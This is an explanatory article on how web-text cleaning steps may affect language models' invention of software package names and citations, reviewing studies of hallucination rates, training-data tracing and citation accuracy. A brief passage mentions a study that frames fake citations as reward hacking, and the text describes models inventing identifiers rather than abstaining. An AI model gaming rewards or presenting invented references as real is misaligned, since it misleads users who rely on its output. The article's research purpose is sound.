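# Training data filtering and invented identifiers: how cleaning steps may affect package names and citations

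## How web pages become training text, and what an exact identifier is

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. These models can write fluent prose and working software, but they sometimes invent strings that have to be exact, such as the name of a software package that nobody has published or a reference to an article that nobody wrote. One possible cause is how developers prepare the text that the models learn from. Developers discard most of what they collect from the web, for good reasons, but the discarded text may include many of the places where package names and references appear. Whether this cleaning makes invented names and references systematically more common is an open question.

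### Pretraining and its raw material

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs a very large body of text, the corpus, through the model. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model gives a high probability to each next token (a word or a fragment of a word), given the tokens before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a model that approximates the distribution of its training text.

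Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built an open collection of 15 trillion tokens from 96 of those snapshots. Raw web text contains gibberish, boilerplate and many duplicates, and they note that training on such "unnatural" language can harm a model. Many companies treat their cleaning methods as trade secrets, so outsiders learn about the process mostly from open projects and the technical reports that some developers publish.

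### One page through the pipeline

An installation guide for OpenCV, a library for image processing, might have a menu down the left side and a few paragraphs explaining what the library does. A code block would give two commands: `pip install opencv-python==4.10.0.84`, which downloads the software, and `import cv2`, which loads it into a program. A table would pair versions of the library with versions of the Python language. The page would end with a short list of references, each with its DOI (the permanent code that identifies a publication), and a footer with a contact address.

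A web page arrives as HTML, the markup that tells a browser what to display. An extractor turns it into plain text and tries to keep only the main content, because HTML is full of navigation bars, hidden elements and styling (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond a Single Extractor*). *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a recent web corpus, also counts headers, footers and advertisements as noise. Some common extractors also strip the indentation from code blocks, according to *AICC* (2025). Developers accept such losses because careful extraction produces better models. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained small models on the ready-made plain text that Common Crawl supplies and on the output of two stricter extractors. The average score over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, rose from 20.7 with Common Crawl's text to 24.1 with one extractor and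 24.5 with the other.

The next filters check language and form. A small classifier estimates which language the page is in. FineWeb keeps a page as English if the classifier's score is at least 0.65, which is true of about 40% of all documents, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), its multilingual successor. Hand-written rules then reject pages that are very short, repetitive or full of symbols, or on which few lines end in punctuation. An essay passes easily, but the OpenCV guide comes closer to the limits because of its commands and table rows. Rules of this kind take little enough compute to run on every page. In the pipeline that *Olmo 3* (2025) documents for an open family of models, a blocklist of web addresses, the rules and the language check together cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The benefit of a single rule is modest. Three that Penedo and colleagues devised removed about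 22% of the tokens and raised their average benchmark score by about 1%.

To protect privacy, FineWeb's makers masked email addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, before releasing the dataset. In the OpenCV guide, a mask would have replaced the contact address if the extractor had left it in. It could also replace the version number 4.10.0.84, which has the same form as an IP address. Other developers remove whole documents. The *Olmo 3* team used language models to find PDF files that exposed sensitive information about a person, but kept types of document meant for the public, such as conference papers that list their authors' names and employers. This step removed 4.9% of the PDF files.

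By this stage the pipeline has probably collected many copies of the same guide, because crawlers return to a site and other sites mirror it. Deduplication removes the extra copies. A program finds exact copies by comparing short fingerprints computed from each document's text, and near copies by comparing overlapping runs of words. Exact copies made up 67% of the filtered pool in *Olmo 3* and almost 78% of the raw documents in *CuraWeb*. A further pass in the Olmo pipeline removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from inside documents, often headers and footers, but kept at least one copy of each. After all three passes, 9.7 billion documents remained. The DataComp-LM team gives two reasons for deduplicating: it increases the diversity of the data and reduces memorisation, the storing of training text word for word. Less memorisation is usually good, especially for privacy, but it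 has a drawback for package names, because a model that cannot look a name up must rely mostly on having memorised it.

Last, a quality classifier scores the remaining documents, and the developer keeps or favours those with high scores. Penedo and colleagues had a language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a much smaller model to predict the ratings, and kept every page that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. They also trained two models of the same size on equal amounts of text, one from the full collection and one from the educational subset. Training on the subset raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, which consists of school science questions.

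Quality filtering also reduces the computation needed for training. Li and colleagues used a classifier as the key step in filtering data for a DataComp-LM model, which beat the previous best model trained on open data by 6.6 percentage points on MMLU with 40% less computation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a newer classifier. The DataComp-LM classifier would have required about 1.35 times as much computation to match its results on general web text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) also reports that strict filtering significantly improved learning efficiency.

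Not every developer follows this order or treats technical pages the same way, so a flaw in one pipeline may be absent from another. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training*, describe using operations that need little compute for most of the data and large models only for the remainder. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish model, places masking between the rules and the quality classifier and deduplicates last, whereas the Olmo team deduplicated before scoring. Reflection wrote its own parser to preserve code and mathematics, and it separates technical pages from the rest before applying any rules, because the usual rules discarded too many of them. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deliberately keeping some middling and poor text to retain rare topics.

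The gains are real, but they come from the eight benchmarks that guided FineWeb's design choices, all of which are multiple-choice. None of them requires the model to write out an installation command or a reference, so a filter could raise all eight scores while making the model worse at both.

### What makes an identifier exact

An exact identifier is a string that works only if every character is correct. Examples are package names, DOIs, references, version numbers and web addresses. They differ from ordinary facts in several ways.

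An identifier has to be exactly right to work. A DOI with one wrong digit leads to a different article or to none, while a person who dates a battle one year too late still knows roughly when it happened. Paraphrasing also loses the identifier. A model can learn that Paris is the capital of France from thousands of pages that each word it differently, but a page that advises readers to "install the OpenCV bindings for Python" does not help it learn the string `opencv-python`.

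General knowledge is not enough to work out the exact string either. Kalai and colleagues call facts "arbitrary facts" when the data contain no pattern to learn, and their main example is birthdays. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles, each plausible for a computer scientist. Most identifiers are only partly arbitrary. A package name often resembles the name of its library, which helps a model guess correctly but also makes its wrong guesses believable.

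Such a guess can be wrong in Python because the package name, which is used to install a package from a registry, can differ from the import name, which is used to load it in code. The two usually match, but the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* warns that this is only a convention, which PyPI, the main Python registry, does not enforce. For example, the image library Pillow loads as `PIL` because it began as an offshoot of an older project of that name. OpenCV users install `opencv-python` but import `cv2`, as explained in *Import cv2 into program*, a thread on the project's forum. Some people confuse the two names. In *I can't install cv2 with pip. Why?*, a thread on the Python forum, the replies explain that PyPI has no package called `cv2`. The installer ignores differences in case and between hyphens and underscores, but with any other error the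 installation either fails or installs a different package. The Python Packaging User Guide cautions that installing a package by its import name may bring in an unintended and even malicious one.

Identifiers also tend to appear in the parts of a page that filters are likely to treat as clutter. On the OpenCV guide, the package name is in the code block, the version numbers are in the table and the DOIs are in the reference list, and none of them needs a full sentence around it. Some pipelines remove such material deliberately. Reflection trained a classifier to drop low-information pages from PDF files, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists indexes and "bare reference lists" among its targets. The *Olmo 3* team excluded PDF files that were more than 30% tables and deleted URL references from the rest. These choices are sensible for teaching a model general language and reasoning,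 since a page of references explains nothing, but such pages are among the densest sources of exact identifiers on the web.

Besides web pages, Olmo's training mix includes code from GitHub and the LaTeX source of scientific papers, so a name that disappears from a web page may survive there many times over. This probably protects some names better than others. Every program that uses OpenCV contains the line `import cv2`, but the package name appears mainly in installation instructions and in the files where a project declares its dependencies. Some of those are configuration files, which Reflection thinned out in its code corpus.

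### Confabulation and systematic error

The US standards agency NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" and treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as informal names for the same thing. Most research papers prefer "hallucination". The following sections use "confabulation" and "hallucination" to mean fluent, plausible and false output, but usually say "invented" instead.

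Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define "confabulation" more narrowly, as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently. This definition suits their purpose of detecting errors by asking the same question several times. But it would rule out a package name that a model invents in the same form every time, so the wider sense is more useful here.

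"Systematic" comes from the science of measurement. JCGM, the committee responsible for the field's international vocabulary, defines systematic error as the part of an error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats the measurement. Random error varies unpredictably. IUPAC's dictionary of chemistry terms extends the idea from quantities to names and categories in its entry for *systematic examination error*. For example, the right label is B, but repeated examinations keep returning C and E as well. For language models, a systematic error is one that recurs in a predictable class of cases, even if the wrong string varies. If a model produced a different false DOI at every attempt, but did so mainly for articles whose DOIs appear only in reference lists, the error would still be systematic.

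### The three links

The claim that cleaning makes invented identifiers systematically more common depends on a chain of three links:

1. **Removal.** The cleaning step takes out text that contains exact identifiers, and enough of it that the surviving copies do not make up for the loss.
2. **Accuracy.** The removal makes the model less accurate on those identifiers.
3. **Invention.** Where the model lacks the right string, it produces a false one instead of abstaining, that is, declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

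Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A filter might delete a million reference lists, but all their entries could still appear in scientific papers in the training data. It might remove correct occurrences of a name that the model had already learned from other occurrences, or remove so many misspelt ones that accuracy improves. A model that has not learned an identifier could also generate "I don't know" instead of inventing one.

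To test the whole chain at once, researchers could train two models identically except for one cleaning step, then count the invented package names and references in each model's output. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Existing evidence covers the links separately, and each later section states which links its evidence supports.

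## Invented package names: rates, forms and traces in training data

Package names are the easiest invented identifiers to count because a program can look up every name in a registry. Counts from 2024 and 2026 establish part of the third link, that models regularly write names nobody has published when they could have abstained. The counts do not show that cleaning causes this. Researchers found many of the invented names in training corpora, so some of these errors probably come from text that survived cleaning.

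### Rates in 2024 and 2026

The usual baseline is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and the other half were short coding tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. The team took package names from any install commands in the generated code. It also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, then repeated the original task and asked which packages would help. A name counted as invented if it was missing from the January 2024 lists of all packages on PyPI and on npm, the main JavaScript registry.

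The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of them did not exist. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. In Python, GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and CodeLlama 7B the highest, 26.12%. The true rates may be slightly higher, because an invented name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and obtained 199,840 responses. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, rests on live lookups in both registries. It also compares dates, so that a package still counts as invented if somebody registered it only after the model had written its name. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package mentions were inventions:

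| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, invents package names at about the same rate as the commercial models, so the wide gap seen in 2024 between open and commercial models has closed among the leading ones. The lowest rate for any model fell from 4.00% in 2024 to 1.67% for JavaScript, but rose from 3.59% to 4.38% for Python.

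These comparisons are rough because the two studies identified package names differently, though they used the same prompts. Churilov took the names from import statements and install commands instead of asking the models for lists. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, and if the newer models trained on them, the 2026 rates are too low. Developers have released stronger models since April, but nobody appears to have published a comparable count for them.

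*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python across eight models, at least two of which have only 1.3 to 1.5 billion parameters. The average would have been 32.3% if the checker had counted modules from Python's standard library as invented packages. PyPI does not list these modules because they come with Python and don't need to be installed.

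### Why the errors are systematic

Import names such as `cv2` cause a similar counting problem. They are wrong only in an install command, but earlier versions of Churilov's paper also counted them as inventions in correct import statements. The fourth version uses a table of about 1,157 common import names to exclude the correct imports, but still counts any name that a model offered at least once for installation. This was the largest correction for every model, and together with some smaller ones it lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

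Rarer import names are missing from the table, so they still count as inventions. They inflate mainly the Python rates, because JavaScript code normally loads a package under the name used to install it. Churilov points out that Python's rate remains 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points higher than JavaScript's after the correction, and suggests that Python's mixture of naming styles makes it easier to form plausible wrong names. The import names missing from the table could explain part of that difference. In 2024, JavaScript had the higher average rate, at 21.3% compared with 15.8% for Python.

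Many invented names also recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same false name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Random slips would explain the names that never came back, but hardly those that always did. The team also restricted the models to their more probable tokens, which should reduce random slips, but the rate of invented names rose slightly. The persistent names are therefore probably among the models' most likely continuations.

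Repetition across models is more limited. In the 2024 data, 81% of the distinct invented names came from a single model. But Churilov found 104 names that all five models of 2026 had invented, 88 on PyPI and 16 on npm. These are fewer than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names, but they account for 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Some concentration is inevitable, because a name that is invented often is more likely to appear in all five models.

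Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a real package (one character added, deleted or changed), and 81 are within two edits. This is weak evidence that they are misremembered real names, because PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm has 4.2 million, so an invented name can easily be close to a real one by chance. In the larger and more varied 2024 set, only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two edits of a real one, and nearly half were at least six edits away. Most of those were new combinations rather than misspellings.

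Models from competing companies could invent the same package name because they learned from similar web pages. Churilov suggests that tutorials and documentation often refer to a package by its import name or an informal name, and that every company collects those pages. Churilov also suggests that naming patterns could be a cause. For example, `@ember/service` looks like an npm package but is a module inside the main package of Ember, a web framework. Churilov did not test either explanation, and both attribute the false names to text the models saw in training rather than to text that a filter removed.

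Predictable names are also a security problem. Slopsquatting means registering a name that models tend to invent and uploading malware under it, so that anyone who runs the model's install command downloads the malware. Seth Larson proposed the word in a conversation with Andrew Nesbitt in April 2025, according to Nesbitt's blog post *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). Only 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names were registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

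Missing knowledge may not be the only cause of invented names. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether each name in a mix of real and invented ones was a valid Python package. Three of the models were right more than 75% of the time, including on names from their own output. So a model can write a name in code that it would often reject when asked directly. This matters for the third link because it suggests that some inventions would persist even if the training data contained every correct name.

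Training data can still change the rate considerably. The same team trained two models further on about 560,000 responses from the experiment, after removing every invented package. The rate fell from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama 7B. But DeepSeek's score on a standard test of working code also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. This was extra training on clean examples, which differs from removing text before pretraining. The paper lists the effect of training data and its pre-processing among its open questions.

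### Rare functions and smaller languages

If cleaning makes some identifiers rarer, its effect depends partly on how accuracy varies with frequency. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) measured this with CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks. Each task stops just before a call to a function from the Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure software development kits, and the model has to write the call. Like package names, these function names are exact identifiers, but no registry lists them as packages. The team counted how often each function occurs in The Stack v2, a large open collection of source code, and treated a call as valid if its name and arguments fitted the official documentation.

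GPT-4o wrote a valid call in 93.66% of tasks when the function occurred more than 100 times in the collection, 78.67% when it occurred 11 to 100 times, and 38.58% when it occurred ten times or fewer. StarCoder2-15B showed the same pattern, at 88.78%, 57.33% and 24.72%. Its result is more informative because its developers trained it on The Stack v2, so the counts come from its own training data. The benchmark is from 2024, and current models would presumably score higher, though the relation with frequency may well remain.

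On tasks involving rare functions, between 53% and 59% of the invalid calls by the largest model in each of the five families tested used a function that does not exist. The rest used the right function with the wrong arguments, or a real function that did something else. By this count, GPT-4o invented a function in about a third of all low-frequency tasks.

The team balanced the number of required arguments within each frequency group to try to keep rare functions from also being harder to use. For the small StarCoder2-3B model, adding the right function's name and arguments to the prompt raised the share of valid calls from 41.80% to 86.82% across all tasks, which also suggests that the missing information was the main obstacle.

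CloudAPIBench therefore supports the second and third links. Models are less accurate on rare functions, and they often give a false name instead of the right one, as the theory of rare facts would predict. The study does not test the first link because it did not remove any text. The functions were rare because few programmers had used them in public code. Rare functions also tend to be newer, and the benchmark cannot fully separate the effect of scarcity from that of age.

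Rust, a language for low-level software, looks like a natural test of a smaller ecosystem. One large code dataset holds about 40 gigabytes of Rust, against 190 of Python and 480 of JavaScript. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) extracted 48,494 references to crates (Rust packages) from code written by six models and classed 22.23% as invented. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 16.18%, more than three times what Churilov found for that model in Python and JavaScript. Model size made no clear difference. Six versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all had rates between 18.78% and 21.62%. Zheng, Guan and Liu conjecture that the amount of Rust in the training data matters more than model size.

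The count is too unreliable to support that conclusion. About 45% of the names counted as invented were real Rust modules such as `thread`, which the paper attributes to models mistaking modules for crates. But the extraction program treats a name before a double colon as a crate, so it can misread a correct Rust program that declares `use std::thread` and then writes `thread::spawn`. Other frequent entries, such as `trefcell` and `ttcplistener`, look like the standard types `RefCell` and `TcpListener` with a stray letter from a parsing error.

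A third of the near-miss names lack a hyphen that a real crate has. But the examples include `httpresponse` and `genericarray`, which are also the lower-case forms of real type names, so some of these names may be types miscounted as crates. Such errors would affect every model alike, which could be why model size seems not to matter. A more reliable test would use Cargo.toml, the file in which a Rust project declares the crates to download.

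### Tracing invented names to training data

The most direct evidence about causes comes from *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), which searched training corpora for the invented names. Its benchmark has 10,923 prompts in nine areas, including 1,085 programming prompts built from Stack Overflow questions. A program extracts every package that the generated Python code imports and marks it as invented if it appears in neither PyPI nor Python's own documentation. Models that regularly wrote code invented packages at rates of 2% to 7%.

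The paper sorts errors by their relation to the training data:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the data contained a false statement, or a true one that misleads outside its original context.
- **Type C:** the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one, so the model overgeneralised.

An error can belong to both Type A and Type B if the corpus contains both the right answer and the wrong one. For packages, the team looked for Type B errors by searching for the invented name. It could search the actual training data of only one model, OLMo, an earlier member of the family that includes Olmo 3, because OLMo's developers had published its corpus, Dolma. For the other models, the team searched substitutes. It used C4, an older cleaned web corpus, for Meta's Llama models, and OpenWebText, an open imitation of the data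 behind GPT-2, for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Corpus searched | Distinct invented names | Found in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma (its own) | 73 | 28 (38%) |
| Llama-2-7B | C4 | 53 | 23 (43%) |
| Llama-2-13B | C4 | 58 | 26 (45%) |
| Llama-2-70B | C4 | 61 | 31 (51%) |
| Llama-3-8B | C4 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Llama-3-70B | C4 | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 38 | 16 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 25 | 13 (52%) |

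To see how the names had got there, the researchers read matching documents for five packages from each model. They found five sources:

- **Local imports.** Programmers split their own projects into files and load them with the same `import` statement that loads a published package. Outside the project, the two look identical.
- **Names that differ in the registry.** The code for a popular web toolkit says `import rest_framework`, but the package on PyPI is `djangorestframework`.
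- **Deprecated packages.** Old code and tutorials still use names that their developers have since abandoned.
- **Classes and functions.** The string is real, but it names a component inside another package.
- **Other programming languages.** The name comes from a program that is not in Python.

The paper does not report how common each source is, but Spracklen and colleagues have figures relevant to two of them. Only 133 of the 76,489 invented Python names in their data (0.17%) were on a list they compiled of 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI, so old names are probably a minor source. Confusion with JavaScript looks more important, since 8.7% of the invented Python names were real packages on npm. Some of those matches must be coincidences, because npm has millions of names.

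These findings fit badly with the simplest version of the filtering hypothesis, in which a filter deletes the right name and the model invents a replacement. Dolma is the corpus that remained after cleaning, and it contained 28 of OLMo's 73 false names. If the model learned those strings there, it was reproducing text from its training data and wrongly presenting it as the name of a real package. More cleaning might help in such cases, for example by removing code that depends on private files. Deletion could more easily explain the other 45 names, which had no match in Dolma, but a model can also build a new name from familiar parts when no filter has removed anything.

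The evidence against the simple account is also limited, most obviously by its use of stand-in corpora. Meta and OpenAI have not disclosed what the Llama and GPT models in the table trained on, so a match in C4 or OpenWebText shows that the string existed on the public web, not that it was in the model's training data. A missing match is also inconclusive, because the real training data may have been much larger. The 72% figure relies on these stand-in corpora, so it is not directly comparable with OLMo's 38%.

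The samples are also small. For the 29 names from Llama-3-70B, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 85%, and for OLMo it runs from about 28% to 50%. Finding a string in the training data also does not prove that it caused the error. For example, one of the names listed for Llama-2-13B is `container`, an ordinary English word that any large web corpus will include.

HALOGEN's checker also has the flaw that Churilov corrected. It compares import names with PyPI's package names, so correct code can count as an invention. Besides `rest_framework`, the published examples include `win32com` and `pythoncom`, which both come with the real package `pywin32`. Correct import names occur in training data, so they raise the share of "invented" names that can be found there. This may help explain why the share rises with model size in both Llama generations. If a larger model makes fewer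 true inventions, correct imports will make up a larger part of what the checker rejects.

Filtering could still contribute indirectly by changing the balance between import names and package names. If an extractor drops the code block with the install command, or a filter removes many of the dependency files, lines such as `import rest_framework` remain in source code without the instruction to install `djangorestframework`. The training data then contains more evidence for the misleading name than for the right one, even though both are still in the corpus. The same could happen with local imports when a pipeline separates a program from the neighbouring files that contain the imported modules.

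HALOGEN's tracing could not have detected this, because it covered only the wrong names and only corpora that had already been cleaned. A test would have to count the right package names too, before and after each cleaning step.

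## Invented citations and how often the real work is cited

A reference is harder to check than a package name. No single registry lists every publication, and a reference has several parts, so it can name a real article and still give the wrong co-authors, pages or DOI. Researchers therefore count different things as invented, and the rates they report for individual models range from about 10% to 98%. They agree more closely that models reproduce famous works much more accurately than obscure ones. This supports the second link if citation counts are a fair guide to what the training data contain.

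### Rates when models work from memory

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 references from ten models without web search, on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The main prompts asked for either the most influential papers on a topic or the most significant recent ones. They told the models to list at least eight papers but to cite only those they were confident existed. These instructions conflict when a model can recall fewer than eight.

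A program then searched three databases for each reference and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and the year. Naser counted any reference that scored below 80 as invented. The share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

That threshold is too strict for counting papers that do not exist. When a second model with web search checked 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were real. Accepting all references in that band lowers the range to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the overall rate from about 42% to 17%. The lower figures are better estimates of how often these models cite a non-existent paper, because the higher ones also include real papers with errors in their details.

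Two of Naser's other results need similar care. The models wrote no references in 3,030 control responses, but the control prompts told them not to cite anything, so the result shows only that they followed instructions. It doesn't support Naser's conclusion that requests for citations cause the inventions. Every model also did worse on recent papers (74.1% overall) than on influential ones (55.0%). Only the direction of this difference is safe to use, since both figures are higher than the 42% for the whole dataset. The total may be lower because it includes a third set of prompts that supplied real papers to choose from.

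Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, on both the strict and the looser count. Naser suggests that filtering or deduplication may have reduced the newer model's coverage of academic references, or that its safety training may have changed how it answers. Naser had no data that could separate these explanations.

Most of the ten models were small or mid-sized. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included larger and newer ones in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, again without web search. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. In 55.4% of responses, the title matched no paper in four indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. The test may be unusually hard because 50 of the passages were published with an invented reference, and some of those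 passages may have had no obvious real source.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. Only one other model declined more than 3% of the time. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) analysed 42,845 outputs and found that explicit permission to abstain lowered the rate of invention in every condition, most of all for obscure but real topics. The third link therefore depends partly on how developers train models to respond and on what users ask for.

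Results on legal citations depend heavily on what is measured. In *NitiBench+* (2026), the best of 33 models almost never cited a Thai law or section that does not exist, even from memory. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 at recovering the citations in court opinions. The Thai test counts only citations to laws or sections that do not exist, so it misses wrong section numbers that belong to other real sections, as they often do, while the court test requires the correct citation.

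Invented references also recur less than invented package names. When Naser ran the same prompt three times, 88.9% of the references that appeared at least twice matched a real paper, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once. Topaz and colleagues found that their models rarely reproduced the false references originally printed in the passages. Models seem to generate most false references anew, whereas Ravichander and colleagues found many invented package names in training corpora. The errors are still systematic because they are concentrated among recent papers and less prominent subjects.

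### What reaches print

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in large bibliographic databases and then in Google Scholar. Some titles failed to match even before language models were widely used, because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the team treated that earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess.

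By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. If the trend continued to December, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative because they looked only for non-existent titles and would have missed a real title with a false DOI.

These percentages reflect how people use models, so they cannot serve as a model's error rate. They depend on how many researchers ask models for references, whether the tool searches the web, and how many false entries the authors catch. The total also includes references that people found themselves. A model could invent a fifth of its references, and few would reach print if its users checked them.

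The audit matters for future training data because developers train models on published articles, and 85.3% of the unmatched references in a sample of bioRxiv preprints remained in the published versions. Removing bibliographies from papers would therefore also remove a small but growing number of false references.

### Which parts of a reference fail

The most detailed count by field covers models that could search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers. Each model had to return a complete entry in BibTeX, a plain-text format for references. Overall, 83.6% of the fields were correct, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors. The table gives the percentage correct for each field across the three models.

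| Field | All papers | Highly cited | Rarely cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 91.1 | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 |
| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
| Journal or conference | 87.6 | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 82.5 | 57.2 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 |
| DOI | 75.5 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 |
| Issue number | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 |

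The title and author scores are weak evidence of memory, since the prompt contained both. Most of the title errors were small differences in form. The author scoring was also lenient, and accuracy fell to 79.6% when Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname. The numeric fields are more informative. Pages and DOIs were nearly as reliable as the other fields for highly cited papers, but their reliability dropped the most for recent ones.

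Many of these failures were omissions. The models left out 24.9% of the issue numbers and 16.0% of the DOIs, and the missing DOIs made up about two thirds of all DOI failures. Across all fields, the models fabricated only 1.8% of values. With a search tool and a format that allowed gaps, they usually left a field out when they did not have the value.

The fields rank differently in accuracy when models are tested from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch report that in earlier work the title was consistently the most accurate field and the DOI the least. They cite Chelli and colleagues (2024), who found that only 16% to 20% of the DOIs in medical references written by models were correct. In newer results from Topaz and colleagues, about 28% of the responses with a real title gave no DOI or PubMed number that led to the paper. One response paired the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the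 number of an article on orthodontics.

Models also often get co-authors wrong. Among the references from Topaz and colleagues that had both a real title and a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. One plausible reason is that running text usually names only the first author, followed by "et al.", while the full list appears on the paper and in some bibliographies.

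### One invented reference taken apart

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1 to 10. The article does not exist, but much of the entry resembles real ones:

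| Part of the invented reference | Real counterpart |
|---|---|
| Chitturi and Raghunathan | The first two authors of "Form versus function", a 2007 paper on product design (with different initials) |
| Sciandra and Sikora | None identified |
| "RFM and CLV: Using" | The opening of a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, which continues "iso-value curves for customer base analysis" |
| The rest of the title | None identified |
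| The journal | A real journal, though both real papers appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research* |
| Volume 12, 2010 | Close to the journal's real sequence, in which volume 9 dates from 2008 |

Niimi could not search GPT-4.1's training data to confirm that the matching pieces came from these sources. If they did, the data contained the names, the title and the journal, and the model mixed up which ones belonged together.

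Reference lists are one of the main places where those connections appear. Niimi points out that authors and titles also turn up in web discussions, while journals, volumes and pages rarely appear outside bibliographies. Removing bibliographies from training papers could therefore leave a model with many names and titles but less evidence of which belong to the same work. Cleaning could plausibly lead to invented citations in this way, but the example does not show that any text was missing.

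### Niimi's test of citation counts

In the same study, Niimi examined whether GPT-4.1 reproduces a paper's reference more accurately when the paper is cited more often. Niimi chose 20 computer science topics and asked the model for five recent papers on each, which gave 100 references. The model had to return them in JSON, a structured data format, with fields for the author, year, title, journal, volume, issue and pages. Niimi then looked up every reference by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 named a real paper but had errors in the details, and 17 matched nothing.

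To measure accuracy more finely, a program converted each generated reference and its real counterpart into lists of numbers that represent their wording, and calculated how similar the two lists were. A score of 1 means practically identical. Among 81 references to existing papers, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. The fitted line in the extended study, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026), is:

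similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

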